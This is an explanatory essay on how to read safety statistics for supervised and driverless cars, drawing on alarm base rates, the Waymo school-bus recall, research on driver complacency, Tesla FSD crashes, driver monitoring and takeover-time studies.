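The average also depends on whose trips went into it, so two people who own the same car and read the same 99% average can see very different failure rates. Someone who drives into the sun on 30% of their trips would see a failure on 5.5% of trips overall, while someone who drives only at night would see one on 0.1%.

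### Information is worth having only if it can change a choice

Suppose a failure of the system is *L* times as bad as the trouble and risk of driving a trip manually. Relying on the system then makes sense in any condition where *f* × *L* is less than 1. For the invented car, that means relying on it in glare if *L* is below about 5.5, and in clear conditions if *L* is below 1,000.

If a failure is a minor nuisance (*L* = 3, say), the driver should use the system everywhere, and if *L* = 5,000, they should never use it. Knowing about the glare changes neither decision, so it is useful only between those limits. At *L* = 50, a driver going by the average uses the system on every trip, with an average loss of 0.5. Knowing about the glare reduces that to about 0.1, a saving equal to 40% of the loss from driving manually.

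At *L* = 200, the driver who goes by the average wouldn't use the system, because 1% of 200 is more than 1. The driver who knows about the glare would use it on 95% of trips. So telling people when a system fails can make cautious people use it more.

The driver of a supervised system decides from moment to moment whether to watch more closely, cover the brake or take over. For these decisions, the driver needs the failure rate in the current conditions or, better still, a warning a few seconds before a failure. The average is more useful for deciding whether to buy the system, provided the buyer's driving resembles the driving the average is based on.

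A rider in a driverless car chooses only whether to board. An average is the right kind of figure for that decision, ideally one for the same city, hour and weather. A warning halfway through the ride is much less useful, because the rider can't take over the driving. The company decides which conditions its cars drive in. Waymo tightened its weather limits while it worked on a permanent fix for cars that could drive into standing water on faster roads, according to a recall notice (NHTSA, 2026). It also restricted freeway driving as an interim measure after its cars entered closed freeway construction zones, according to another NHTSA notice.

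For a regulator who can only permit or ban a whole fleet, the average is again close to the right figure, because the regulator has to compare the fleet's total harm with that of the human driving it would replace. But regulators can usually restrict a fleet without banning it. In November 2026 California barred Waymo from its freeways after a series of incidents in construction zones, as reported in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, and Waymo then stopped driving on freeways across the US. California couldn't have based that decision on Waymo's published crash comparison, which leaves out freeways.

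### Why most alarms would be false

If a car tends to fail in sun glare, the driver can see when not to rely on it. Other failures come in circumstances that a driver wouldn't recognise, so the car would have to sound an alarm. If failures are rare, even a very good alarm will usually be false when it sounds.

Let *b* be the share of miles that contain a failure, *d* the share of failures that the alarm catches, and *a* the chance of a false alarm on a mile without a failure. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real:

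P(failure | alarm) = *db* / (*db* + *a*(1 − *b*))

Suppose one mile in 10,000 contains a failure, and the alarm catches 99% of failures but also goes off on 1% of the other miles. Over 10,000 miles, the car will give about one real alarm and 100 false ones, so only about 1 alarm in 100 is real. The table shows what happens as the false-alarm rate falls, with everything else unchanged. The last column uses 13,700 miles, the distance the average American driver covers in a year.

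| False alarms, as a share of miles | False alarms in 10,000 miles | Share of alarms that are real | False alarms per driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1 in 102 | 137 a year |
| 0.1% | 10 | 1 in 11 | 14 a year |
| 0.01% | 1 | 1 in 2 | 1 or 2 a year |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 9 in 10 | 1 in 7 years |

Half of all alarms will be real only if false alarms are about as rare as failures. Catching 100% of failures instead of 99% would barely change the share of alarms that are real. A better car makes the problem worse, because if failures became ten times rarer and the alarm stayed the same, only about 1 alarm in 1,000 would be real.

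*Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) argues that collisions are so rare that few of the alarms human drivers get from a warning device will be real, even if the device is sensitive and seldom wrong. Designers can cut false alarms by making the device wait for stronger evidence, but then the alarm comes later or misses more failures. Jones's master's thesis on collision warnings, *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, describes the same trade-off. An earlier warning gives the driver more time to respond but is more likely to be false.

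An alarm that is usually false can still be worth having if responding to it takes little effort. A driver who looks up and moves a foot over the brake 137 times a year loses a few minutes, and one of those alarms might prevent a crash. This assumes that the driver responds to the hundredth alarm as they did to the first, which is doubtful. False alarms are a much bigger problem if a driverless car makes a fallback stop at every alarm. Waymo's fleet drove about 3.9 million miles a week in the spring of 2026, so a false alarm on 1% of those miles would mean about 39,000 needless stops a week, some of them in live traffic.

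It also matters whether the driver can understand why an alarm went off. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, distinguish false alarms, which seem random to the driver, from unnecessary ones, where the software judges a situation hazardous and the driver doesn't. A rule such as "take over in low sun" would produce mostly unnecessary warnings, but the driver would know the reason for each one. For the invented car, the rule would cover 90% of failures, and 18% of the warnings would be real. That is a far higher share than 1 in 100, partly because this car fails more often and partly because its failures are so concentrated in glare.

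### The case for accepting a good average

If automated cars crash less often than human drivers do, keeping them off the road or frightening people out of using them could lead to more deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND tried to estimate how many more in their 2017 report *The Enemy of Good*. They modelled US road deaths in 500 possible futures, varying how fast people adopted automated cars, how fast the cars improved and how safe ordinary cars became.

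RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two possible futures. In one, automated cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average human driver, and become about 90% safer by 2035. In the other, regulators hold them back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. By 2070, the early cars would have saved 1.1 million lives and the late ones 580,000. More generally, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the report found that allowing cars when they were 10% safer saved more lives in the short term "in nearly all conditions" than waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer, and saved more in the long term under every combination of conditions the researchers tried.

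The early start does so well mainly because people replace their cars slowly. It takes 40 years for automated cars to reach 80% of miles in the first future, so a 20-year head start is valuable. The result also depends on the cars getting much better after they go on sale, which Kalra and Groves expect because the software learns from more driving. If the cars stayed only 10% safer, then even replacing every human driver would have saved about 3,700 of the 37,000 people who died on US roads in 2016. (Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a company developing automated vehicles. RAND discloses this and says he had no influence on the report.)

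The same reasoning applies to warnings about supervised systems. In an invented example, manual driving has a crash rate of 1 in all conditions, while a system with a driver watching has a rate of 0.3 normally and 4.3 in glare. If 5% of driving is in glare, people who use the system everywhere crash at a rate of 0.5, and those who switch it off in glare crash at about 0.34. But anyone who responds to a warning about glare by giving up the system altogether goes back to a rate of 1. If more than a quarter of users do that, the warning causes more crashes than it prevents.

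So a warning can do harm, but only if it deters many people. A warning limited to glare also interferes much less than the delay that Kalra and Groves studied, because it leaves 95% of the driving unaffected. Kalra thought the right threshold for putting cars on sale was probably somewhere between slightly better than the average driver and nearly perfect, and she worried that public anger over one crash could halt the whole industry.

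### Koopman's objection

Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen reply to this argument in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024). They accept that automated cars should do less total harm than human drivers, and call this "necessary but insufficient" because a total doesn't show who gets hurt or whether the same failure keeps happening.

They imagine a technology that halves road deaths, but every person it harms is a child getting on or off a school bus. Fewer people die overall, but one group is worse off, a problem they call risk transfer. They think the public would reject such a technology, especially if the people at greater risk were already vulnerable and gained nothing from the cars.

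This is incomplete as a moral argument. If deaths did fall by half, going back to human drivers would kill more people, and those people matter as much as the children. Koopman and Widen are mostly predicting what the public will accept, and a defender of Kalra and Groves could answer that the public ought to accept the cars.

The point about repeated failures is harder to answer. When the same failure keeps happening and a design change could prevent it at reasonable cost, the company can fix it without giving up the lives the cars save. A good average may justify having the cars on the road, but it doesn't justify leaving a fixable fault in them.

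Koopman and Widen add that courts don't excuse a negligent act because the person has a good record. Saving 1,000 lives, they say, doesn't entitle someone to commit a homicide. They want the law to treat a computer that runs a red light as it would treat a person who did the same, even if the fleet rarely runs red lights.

Every car in a fleet also runs the same software, so a bad update or a power cut that turns off the traffic lights can make hundreds of them fail together. Human drivers make their mistakes more or less independently. A fleet's good average so far is therefore weaker evidence about its future safety than the number of miles suggests.

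A car's overall safety record can also hide a harmful feature. In another of their examples, a car is 10% safer than average because of its automatic emergency braking, even though switching on its automated driving makes it more dangerous. Comparing Tesla's FSD with the average American car could hide the same problem.

### Waymo and the school buses

A real case similar to Koopman and Widen's school-bus example began the year after they published it, though no child was hurt. US drivers generally have to stop, and stay stopped, while a school bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo with no one at the wheel stopped for a bus, then drove around its front and down the other side, passing close to students who were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. It had only one report, but reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a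 stopped school bus* (2025) that a fleet driving two million miles a week had very likely done this before.

On 20 November, the Austin school district wrote to Waymo in a letter titled *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) that Waymo's cars had illegally passed the district's buses 19 times since the start of the school year, about 1.5 times a week. In one case described in the letter, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road.

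Waymo explained the cause in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that stops them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other vehicles would do. Some cars that had correctly stopped for a bus then calculated that they were blocking it, and moved off to clear its path. All 3,067 cars in the recall had the fault, and a passenger would have had no warning of it.

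None of these incidents led to a collision, so they do not raise Waymo's published crash rates. Bloomberg Government's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) reports that when Waymo announced the recall, it also said it has twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers do. That may well be true, but a parent at an Austin bus stop could not tell from it what the next Waymo would do.

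Waymo sent out corrected software between 5 and 17 November. The school district complained that five of the 19 violations came after Waymo's 5 November letter about the update, though some of those cars may not have received the new software yet. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which a wait for the update can't explain because the rollout had ended.

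The January incident had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate carmakers, published its preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The query was a kind of failure signal, but the worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

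The case is still open, and on 9 November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The inquiry covers 2,895 cars, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

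Waymo also says that its cars behave better around school buses than people do. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes its chief safety officer as pointing out that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 of these violations a year. At 1.5 a week, Waymo would commit about 54 in a 36-week school year, or roughly one for every 185 by human drivers. If Waymo did less than about 1 in 185 of the miles driven near Austin's school buses, its cars were worse than the local drivers that autumn. Waymo says it meets thousands of school buses a week nationwide, but that figure isn't enough to work out its share in Austin.

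The school district's police pointed out that about 98% of the people who got a ticket for passing a bus in the first semester didn't get a second one, while Waymo kept getting them. This comparison isn't quite fair to Waymo, because its fleet was covering as many miles in a week as an average driver does in almost 150 years, and so had far more chances to repeat the mistake. But it is a reasonable complaint about shared software, because a ticket can change how one person drives, while a correction to Waymo's software changes how every car drives, and without one they all keep making the mistake.

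The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee they would obey the law. Waymo refused. By its own figures, every million miles driven by humans instead of its cars would lead to about three more injury crashes, and some of those drivers would pass school buses too. This is Kalra and Groves's argument applied to one city. On the other side, the children at the bus stop had no say in whether to rely on the car, and the halt would have lasted only until Waymo fixed the fault. How much harm a halt would have done depends on how many miles Waymo drives in Austin during those hours and what its passengers would have done instead, and the people arguing over it in public didn't have either figure.

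## Why do drivers stop watching a car that nearly always drives well?

Many drivers of supervised systems stop watching the road. Some trust the system too much because someone told them it was very good, and others because they have used it for months without anything going wrong. A company can correct a misleading claim fairly easily, but it has no similarly easy way to correct over-trust that comes from a driver's own experience.

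### What a stated figure does to trust

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports the best experiments on stated accuracy, though they involved speed dating rather than driving. In them, 1,994 online workers predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their dates again. For each of 40 dates, a participant made a guess, saw a computer model's prediction and could then switch to it. Some participants read that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and others got no figure. The model made the same 40 predictions for everyone, so differences between the groups came from the stated figure.

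People who read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate generally switched to its answer more often than other participants. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in switching. Halfway through, participants saw their own score so far and the model's, which was always 80%. After that, the stated accuracy explained 1.4% of the variation. A bonus of ten cents for each right answer made no detectable difference.

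How much the claim still mattered depended on what people had seen the model do. In a second experiment, with 757 people, the model got either 55% or 100% of the first 20 predictions right. Among people who had seen a perfect score, those who had read 90% still trusted the model more than those who had read 60%. Among people who had seen 55%, the claim no longer had a detectable effect. (A third experiment, with 1,042 people, compared claims of 50% and 90%, and with that wider gap the claim mattered even after a score of 55%.)

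A new owner of a supervised car usually sees a nearly perfect record at first. If a system fails on one trip in 100, about 60% of owners will see no failure in their first 50 trips. Their experience would also fit a system that works 99.9% of the time.

Barg-Walkow and Rogers (2015), in *The Effect of Incorrect Reliability Information on Expectations, Perceptions, and Use*, told participants that an automated aid was 90%, 75% or 60% reliable, then had them use it over several days while doing two tasks at once. The aid was actually 75% reliable. Those told 90% judged its reliability about correctly after the first day. Those told 60% still underrated it at the end, two days later in one experiment and four in the other. The groups hardly differed in how much they used the aid.

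This suggests that experience soon corrects an inflated claim when errors are frequent. The aid in the experiment was wrong a quarter of the time, so users had plenty of errors to learn from on the first day, whereas a driver might wait months for one.

Telling people how reliable a machine is can also help them. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, a study of people looking for underwater mines, describes earlier research in which operators who knew a system's reliability relied on it more appropriately, while those who didn't know developed unrealistic expectations. So an accurate figure needn't cause over-trust if it measures what the user needs to know. Tesla's collision rate for FSD doesn't show how safely the car drives on its own, because it measures the car and an attentive driver together.

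The way a car is introduced to people can also change how much they watch the road. In a driving-simulator experiment on conditional automation, 40 people took a 17-minute motorway trip with another task to do on the way. Beforehand, they were given an introduction designed either to raise their trust or to lower it. The high-trust group spent more time looking at the task and less at the road. They took over 1.15 seconds later on average when they had to avoid an obstacle, and six of them hit it, compared with nobody in the low-trust group. If the groups were the same size, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about one time in 50. But the experiment varied a general introduction rather than a safety statistic, and conditional automation allows the driver to look away.

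No published study appears to have tested whether crash statistics like Tesla's or Waymo's change how real car users behave. *Anticipated emotions associated with trust in autonomous vehicles* (2022) comes fairly close. Its low-trust participants read that self-driving vehicles had 0.36 injuries per crash and human-driven ones had 0.25. They also read other negative information and watched a video of an automated car failing, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the statistic. The experiment measured trust and emotions rather than attention to a real road.

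A good crash record might not persuade many sceptics. In three studies, 4,566 people were reluctant to use automated cars unless they were extremely safe, partly because people tend to think they drive better than average. But people who already own a supervised system may react differently.

### What drivers think the systems can do

Many owners have probably never looked at a crash statistic, but they all know the product's name. In 2018 the motoring organisation AAA reported in *What's In A Name?* that 40% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot, ProPILOT or Pilot Assist to be able to drive the car by themselves.

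In *What's in a name?*, Teoh (2020) surveyed 2,005 US drivers by telephone about five supervised systems. Participants heard only the name of each system, not the brand of car, according to Ratchet+Wrench's *IIHS Report* (2019). For Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel. No more than a third thought so for any other system, including Cadillac's Super Cruise, the only one of the five designed for hands-free driving.

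Tesla objected that the survey wasn't of Tesla owners, as Consumer Watchdog's *Misconceptions about Tesla’s Autopilot feature were found to be especially common* reports. That was a fair objection, and a later IIHS survey, published in 2022 by Alexandra Mueller and colleagues, helps to answer it. It covered about 600 people who regularly used one of three supervised systems. Among Super Cruise users, 53% said they were comfortable treating their cars as self-driving, compared with 42% for Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist.

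Super Cruise had the worst result despite its fairly modest name. Its users could take their hands off the wheel, and that experience may have influenced them more than the name did. People who already trusted automation may also have been more likely to buy it. Whatever the cause, many owners held a false and dangerous belief about their cars.

*Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System* (Singer and Jenness, 2020) tested the effect of marketing by giving 90 people a short introduction to a supervised system. New Jersey 101.5's *AAA study* reports that half heard it called "AutonoDrive", with a description emphasizing its capabilities and convenience, while the other half heard it called "DriveAssist", with more about its limits and the driver's responsibility. According to Global Fleet Management's *ADAS systems inflate automated driving capabilities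 to users, AAA finds*, 45% of the AutonoDrive group said the system would make them more comfortable using a handheld phone, compared with 13% of the DriveAssist group. The difference is large, but because the descriptions differed too, it doesn't show how much the name contributed.

Tesla added "(Supervised)" to the name of FSD. But when someone asked its chief executive, Elon Musk, in December 2025 whether drivers could text while using it, he replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes", according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). Texting at the wheel is illegal in nearly every US state. The same article reports that Tesla offered to call the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe after Germany's transport ministry objected to the existing name.

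Even a driver who ignores all marketing could misjudge the system. In *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026) quote a warning from NHTSA's 2018 guidance that a very good supervised system and one with conditional automation may look the same to the average driver. Both steer, brake and keep their distance, so a driver can't tell from how the car drives whether they have to keep watching.

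### Why people miss the failures of a reliable machine

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial plant operators, described how designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then ask a person to watch the machine and step in when it fails. But she cited research showing that even a highly motivated person can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. The operator also gets out of practice at the task they will have to take over, probably in difficult circumstances.

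Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh measured the problem in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Participants in a simple flight simulator steered and managed the fuel while a computer monitored the engine gauges. The computer sometimes missed a fault, which the participant had to notice and correct. People caught about 33% of the missed faults when the computer's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it alternated between high and low.

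People caught nearly all the faults when watching the gauges was their only task, so the computer's consistency led them to miss faults only when they had something else to attend to. Drivers who let the car steer have few other driving tasks, but most have a phone that can distract them.

That experiment mainly shows the effect of constant reliability. Nathan Bailey and Mark Scerbo (2007) varied how reliable the machine was and found that people monitored the more reliable one less well. They also trusted it more, and the more they trusted it, the worse they monitored it. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded in a 2010 review that experts become complacent as well as beginners, and that practice alone doesn't cure it.

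People also miss rare things when they are looking straight at them. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images for a target object, much as airport staff search X-rays of bags. When half of the images contained a target, the volunteers missed 7% of the targets. When only 1 image in 100 did, they missed 30%.

A more reliable system can therefore be more dangerous. If a car fails every *m* miles and the driver catches a share *s* of those failures, an uncaught failure happens every *m* / (1 − *s*) miles. The figures in the table are invented, except for the 33% in the last row, which comes from the 1993 experiment.

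| Share of failures the driver catches | Car fails every 100 miles | Car fails every 1,000 miles | Car fails every 10,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10,000 miles between uncaught failures | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 90% | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 50% | 200 | 2,000 | 20,000 |
| 33% | 150 | 1,500 | 15,000 |

Suppose a car fails every 100 miles and an attentive driver catches 99% of its failures. If an update makes the car ten times more reliable but the driver then catches only half of its failures, uncaught failures become five times as common. If the car becomes ten times more reliable again, uncaught failures are rarer than they were at the start, even if the driver catches only a third. The most dangerous stage could be in the middle, when the car is reliable enough that drivers stop watching but still fails too often to drive unsupervised.

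Nobody has measured catch rates like these for ordinary owners of current cars, so we can't tell where any particular car falls in the table. The laboratory figures come from short sessions in which the machine failed far more often than a modern car does, and the volunteers at a screen had much less to lose than drivers on the road.

Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, tried to model how trust changes during a drive. They had 16 people use conditional automation in a simulator and repeatedly asked how much they trusted it. The model for trust *T* at time *k* is:

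*T*(*k* + 1) = *aT*(*k*) + *bd*(*k*) + *c*

Here *d* is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere, and *a*, *b* and *c* differ from person to person. On an easy road, each driver's trust moves towards a level of *c* / (1 − *a*). A driver who starts below that level gains some trust on every uneventful stretch, but less each time. If *a* is 0.99 and each step lasts a second, half the gap closes in just over a minute.

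For most of the 16 participants, whether they had the automation on depended on trust, perceived risk or both. The automation never failed in this experiment, but the participants didn't know it wouldn't. The equation includes the difficulty of the road but not the chance of a hidden failure, which the driver can't see. On an easy road, drivers could come to trust a system with a rare and serious fault just as much as one without it. The model fitted several participants well but not all of them, and it doesn't predict where they looked.

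### The case for watching less

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that missing a failure doesn't prove an operator was complacent. Attention is limited, and a sensible operator checks a reliable instrument less often than an unreliable one. Even an operator who divided their attention perfectly would miss some failures. Moray and Inagaki would call an operator complacent only for checking less often than the best possible strategy required.

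If watching has never been useful, a driver who stops is being reasonable, just as people are when they don't watch a lift or a washing machine. This is a good reason not to blame the people in those experiments, and it also explains why telling drivers to pay attention may do little.

But it's a weaker defence of looking away from the road, because crashes are so costly. Suppose a car needs rescuing only once every 10,000 miles, and 1 in 100 missed rescues leads to a crash that costs $1 million in injuries and damage. Without a watching driver, there would be one such crash per million miles. At 60 miles an hour, that is about 16,700 hours of driving, so watching is worth about $60 an hour, which is more than most drivers would gain from texting.

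The driver may also ignore the part of the cost that falls on other people, such as those in nearby cars. If they count only a tenth of it, watching seems worth $6 an hour, and checking the phone starts to look reasonable to the driver.

The driver also has to guess how often the car fails, and a clean record is weak evidence of that. By the rule of three, 2,000 miles without a failure shows with 95% confidence only that the car fails less than about once every 670 miles. A driver who has used the system only on a clear daytime commute knows even less about how it handles a closed freeway at midnight.

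### What drivers do on real roads

In *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT concluded that the drivers they studied did stay alert enough to deal with tricky situations. They put cameras in the cars of 21 Tesla owners, who drove more than 100,000 miles on Autopilot. The researchers reviewed nearly 19,000 occasions when Autopilot disengaged and classed about 8,700 of them as tricky.

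The drivers may have stayed vigilant partly because Autopilot was still fairly bad. They met a tricky situation roughly every ten miles, which gave them frequent practice and reminders not to trust it. They were also early adopters who knew about the cameras. The same drivers might not be as vigilant with a system that needed them once a month.

In *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial* (2021), IIHS and MIT researchers led by Ian Reagan found that drivers became more disengaged over a month with Volvo's Pilot Assist, a supervised system. The researchers lent cars to 20 people in Massachusetts and filmed them. At first, drivers using Pilot Assist were no more likely to show signs of disengagement than when they drove manually. After a month, they were more than twice as likely to use a phone or take both hands off the wheel as at the start, and about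 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. Only half of the volunteers had a car with Pilot Assist, so the exact multiples are very uncertain.

A larger IIHS study of Pilot Assist, published in 2024, followed 29 drivers for about a month. They looked at phones, ate and did other things much more often with the system on than when driving themselves. Distraction generally grew as people got used to the system, although some drivers were distracted from the start. This suggests that some people turn on a supervised system because they want to do something else, and that good experience with it only partly explains why drivers stop watching.

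A 2019 study by the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute for the AAA Foundation also suggests that experience plays a part. Owners who were used to their cars' supervised systems were nearly twice as likely to be distracted with the systems on as with them off. Drivers who had borrowed a car for a few weeks didn't show this pattern. The systems may not have caused all of the difference, because owners may have saved some of their phone use for easy stretches of road, where they were also more likely to have the system on.

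Drivers can also look away from the road without becoming less mentally engaged. Alberto Morando and colleagues at MIT examined 290 occasions when drivers turned off Autopilot in non-critical situations, and found that drivers looked away from the road for longer at a time while Autopilot was on than after they had taken over. Amy McDonnell and colleagues at the University of Utah recorded the brain activity of people driving several cars with supervised systems on real highways, and found no sign that they were less engaged than when driving manually. But the Utah drives were fairly short and part of a research project, so participants had little chance to get bored over weeks of use or to pick up a phone unnoticed.

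Most of these findings are reasonably consistent. People who are new to a system, or whose system often needs correcting, tend to stay attentive, while people who have used a smoother system for weeks tend to do other things. Professional test drivers fit the first group. Mukherjee and colleagues describe interviews with 26 of them, who had seen enough failures to expect more and had learned to take over early and share tips about where the software would go wrong.

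All the systems in these road studies are older than the current version of FSD. Owners of the current version probably see fewer failures than the drivers in the 2019 MIT study did, so their attention may well have fallen further, but nobody has published a comparable study of them.

### The Fairfield crash

Shortly before midnight on 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove into closed lanes on Interstate 80 in Fairfield, California, and hit a parked Highway Patrol car. Officers had closed the lanes after an earlier fatal crash and marked them with cones and flares, and emergency vehicles had their lights flashing. The collision seriously injured the two officers in the patrol car. They have since left hospital, according to NDTV's *Sleeping Driver Using Tesla's Self-Driving Mode Crashes Into Police Car* (2026).

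The 22-year-old driver told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. According to Digital Trends, his statement is the main evidence for this, and investigators hadn't independently confirmed that FSD was active at impact. The car's data logs could show what the system was doing. The Highway Patrol hadn't released the model or the software version.

If the driver's account is true, FSD failed to respond to a closed road, and the car's driver monitoring failed to keep him awake or stop the trip safely. That wouldn't prove he fell asleep because he trusted FSD, since people also fall asleep driving ordinary cars. But a sleeping driver in an ordinary car usually drifts out of the lane quite soon, while a supervised system can keep the car in its lane at freeway speed until it reaches something it can't handle.

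In a statement reported in Mint's *Tesla driver allegedly asleep with Full Self-Driving on?* (2026), the Highway Patrol said that Full Self-Driving is a Level 2 system despite its name and that technology doesn't relieve drivers of their duty to drive safely.

In June 2024, a Tesla hit a police car at the scene of another crash in Fullerton, California. The officer, who was standing outside the police car, jumped clear. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla driver using self-driving mode slammed into police cruiser in Orange County* (2024) reports that the driver admitted using his phone while the car was in "self-driving mode". Police didn't confirm whether that meant Autopilot or FSD.

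### Can the car make the driver pay attention?

Carmakers use driver monitoring to detect drivers who stop watching the road. The simplest kind measures small turning forces on the steering wheel, which show that someone is probably holding it. A camera facing the driver can track their eyes and face instead. If the driver appears inattentive, the system usually shows a message, then adds sounds, and may eventually slow the car or block the driver from using the automation again.

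Drivers do respond to these reminders. In another IIHS study from 2024, 14 people who were new to Autopilot drove a Tesla for about a month. They covered about 12,000 miles on Autopilot and got nearly 3,900 attention reminders, or roughly one every three miles. They usually responded within about three seconds, mostly by nudging the wheel.

The drivers also adapted. Between the first and last weeks, initial reminders became about a quarter more frequent, while escalations to a stronger warning fell by roughly two-thirds. The drivers had learned to respond before the warning escalated. That is good if they looked up promptly, but some may have learned to leave the road unwatched until the next reminder. Those drivers would have no protection if the car failed without warning between reminders.

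Mukherjee and colleagues describe another study, based on interviews with 103 users of Autopilot and FSD. Users said the check for hands on the wheel was easy to get around or misunderstand. Some knowingly broke the rules. Others used the system in unsafe places because they were inexperienced or didn't understand its limits, and the check does little to prevent that.

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about 2.03 million US cars because Autopilot's controls weren't enough to prevent misuse. Digital Trends reports that Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but issued a software update. The update made the visual alerts more prominent, added checks and allowed the car to suspend Autosteer, Autopilot's steering function, for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Four months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate, citing crashes of updated cars and its own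 tests. Those crashes show that the update didn't completely solve the problem, but not whether it reduced the number of crashes.

Since 2024 Tesla has mainly used a cabin camera to monitor drivers, which should be harder to fool than a sensor in the wheel. But according to Tesla's owner's manual, camera monitoring won't activate if something covers the camera, the light is poor, or sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. In July 2026 someone filmed a driver in British Columbia who appeared to be asleep at about 100 km/h, wearing large sunglasses, with two children in the car. Owners have also reportedly fooled the camera with plastic doll heads. A US congressman has cited 43 videos of sleeping drivers, which show that the safeguard can fail but not how often it does.

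Other carmakers' systems have this weakness too. In its first ratings of the safeguards on supervised systems, in March 2024, IIHS rated 11 of 14 poor and none good. The best, Lexus's Teammate, was rated acceptable. IIHS wanted systems to monitor both the driver's gaze and hands, and to escalate quickly when the driver didn't respond. It rated the safeguards' design, not their effect on crashes.

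Even perfect monitoring of drivers' eyes and hands would solve only part of the problem. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track until it came to a stationary car or a large bag in the lane that it would not avoid. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of them crashed while looking at the object. Some had understood that it was there but expected the car to deal with it.

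## Can a driver override the car in time?

A driver who sees that something is wrong usually needs several seconds to take control and correct the problem, and some failures leave less time than that before a crash.

### Ways to take control

The driver of a supervised car can usually take over by pressing the brake, turning the steering wheel firmly enough, or using a button or stalk. These don't all have the same effect. Wang and Zhou (2026) collected takeovers from 99 car models and note in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* that braking commonly switches off the car's speed control. Pressing the accelerator may switch the system off or only override it, depending on the car.

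A robotaxi passenger has much less control than a driver. A Waymo passenger can call a support worker or ask the car to pull over. Pulling over helps if the passenger feels ill or smells smoke, but the car has to find somewhere to stop, which takes too long to prevent an imminent crash. Waymo's remote workers help the car interpret confusing situations, but they can make mistakes, as one did with the school bus in Austin.

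Tesla's Cybercab has no permanently attached brake pedal, accelerator, steering wheel or mirrors. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in a small number of them in Austin on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and will examine how Tesla certified that they meet federal safety standards, including whether it did so by deciding that some of the standards don't apply. The audit doesn't mean NHTSA has found a violation.

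### How long each step takes

To override the car, a driver has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do, move their hands or feet to the controls, and steer or brake. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of 129 experiments, nearly all in driving simulators, with a total of 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, measured from a takeover request or the start of a critical event until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

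Average takeover times in individual experiments ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, depending mostly on how urgent the situation was and what the driver was doing. Even within one experiment, some drivers can take much longer than the average. In a later presentation, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, Martens and Zhang (2020) warn that collisions come from these outliers, and that takeover time doesn't measure how well people drive afterwards.

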